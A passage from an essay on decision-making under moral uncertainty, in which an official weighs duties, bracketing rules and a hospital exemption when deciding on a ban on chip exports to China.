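### Ordinary duties

Most people would expect the official to tell the truth, refuse bribes, and avoid supplying tools to anyone who will use them to persecute others. The last of these favours the ban. She also has some duty not to deprive sick people of better medicine, but many moral views treat helping a persecutor as worse than failing to help a patient.

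DiGiovanni has extended bracketing to moral theories. If the official thinks total consequences matter but can't tell which option has better ones, she sets that theory aside and follows the other theories she finds plausible. Unlike the maximality rule, this approach clearly forbids taking a bribe.

Relying on duties is difficult because they often conflict, and an official has to decide which is stronger. One who distrusts China may think the duty not to help persecutors outweighs the others, while one who has worked in a Chinese hospital may not. It is also odd to ignore the largest effects of a decision just because they are the hardest to predict.

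Changing the ban might help her more than choosing between these rules. Suppose she exempts chips for hospitals, and this removes the loss of −3 without changing anything else. Every rule that compares effects then ranks the new ban above the old one, because the risk of war is the same under both and the people in China are clearly better off under the new one. Both kinds of bracketing now favour the new ban over no ban, as does counting only the first year. The weak point is the assumption that nothing else changes, since the Chinese police might get hold of the hospitals' chips.
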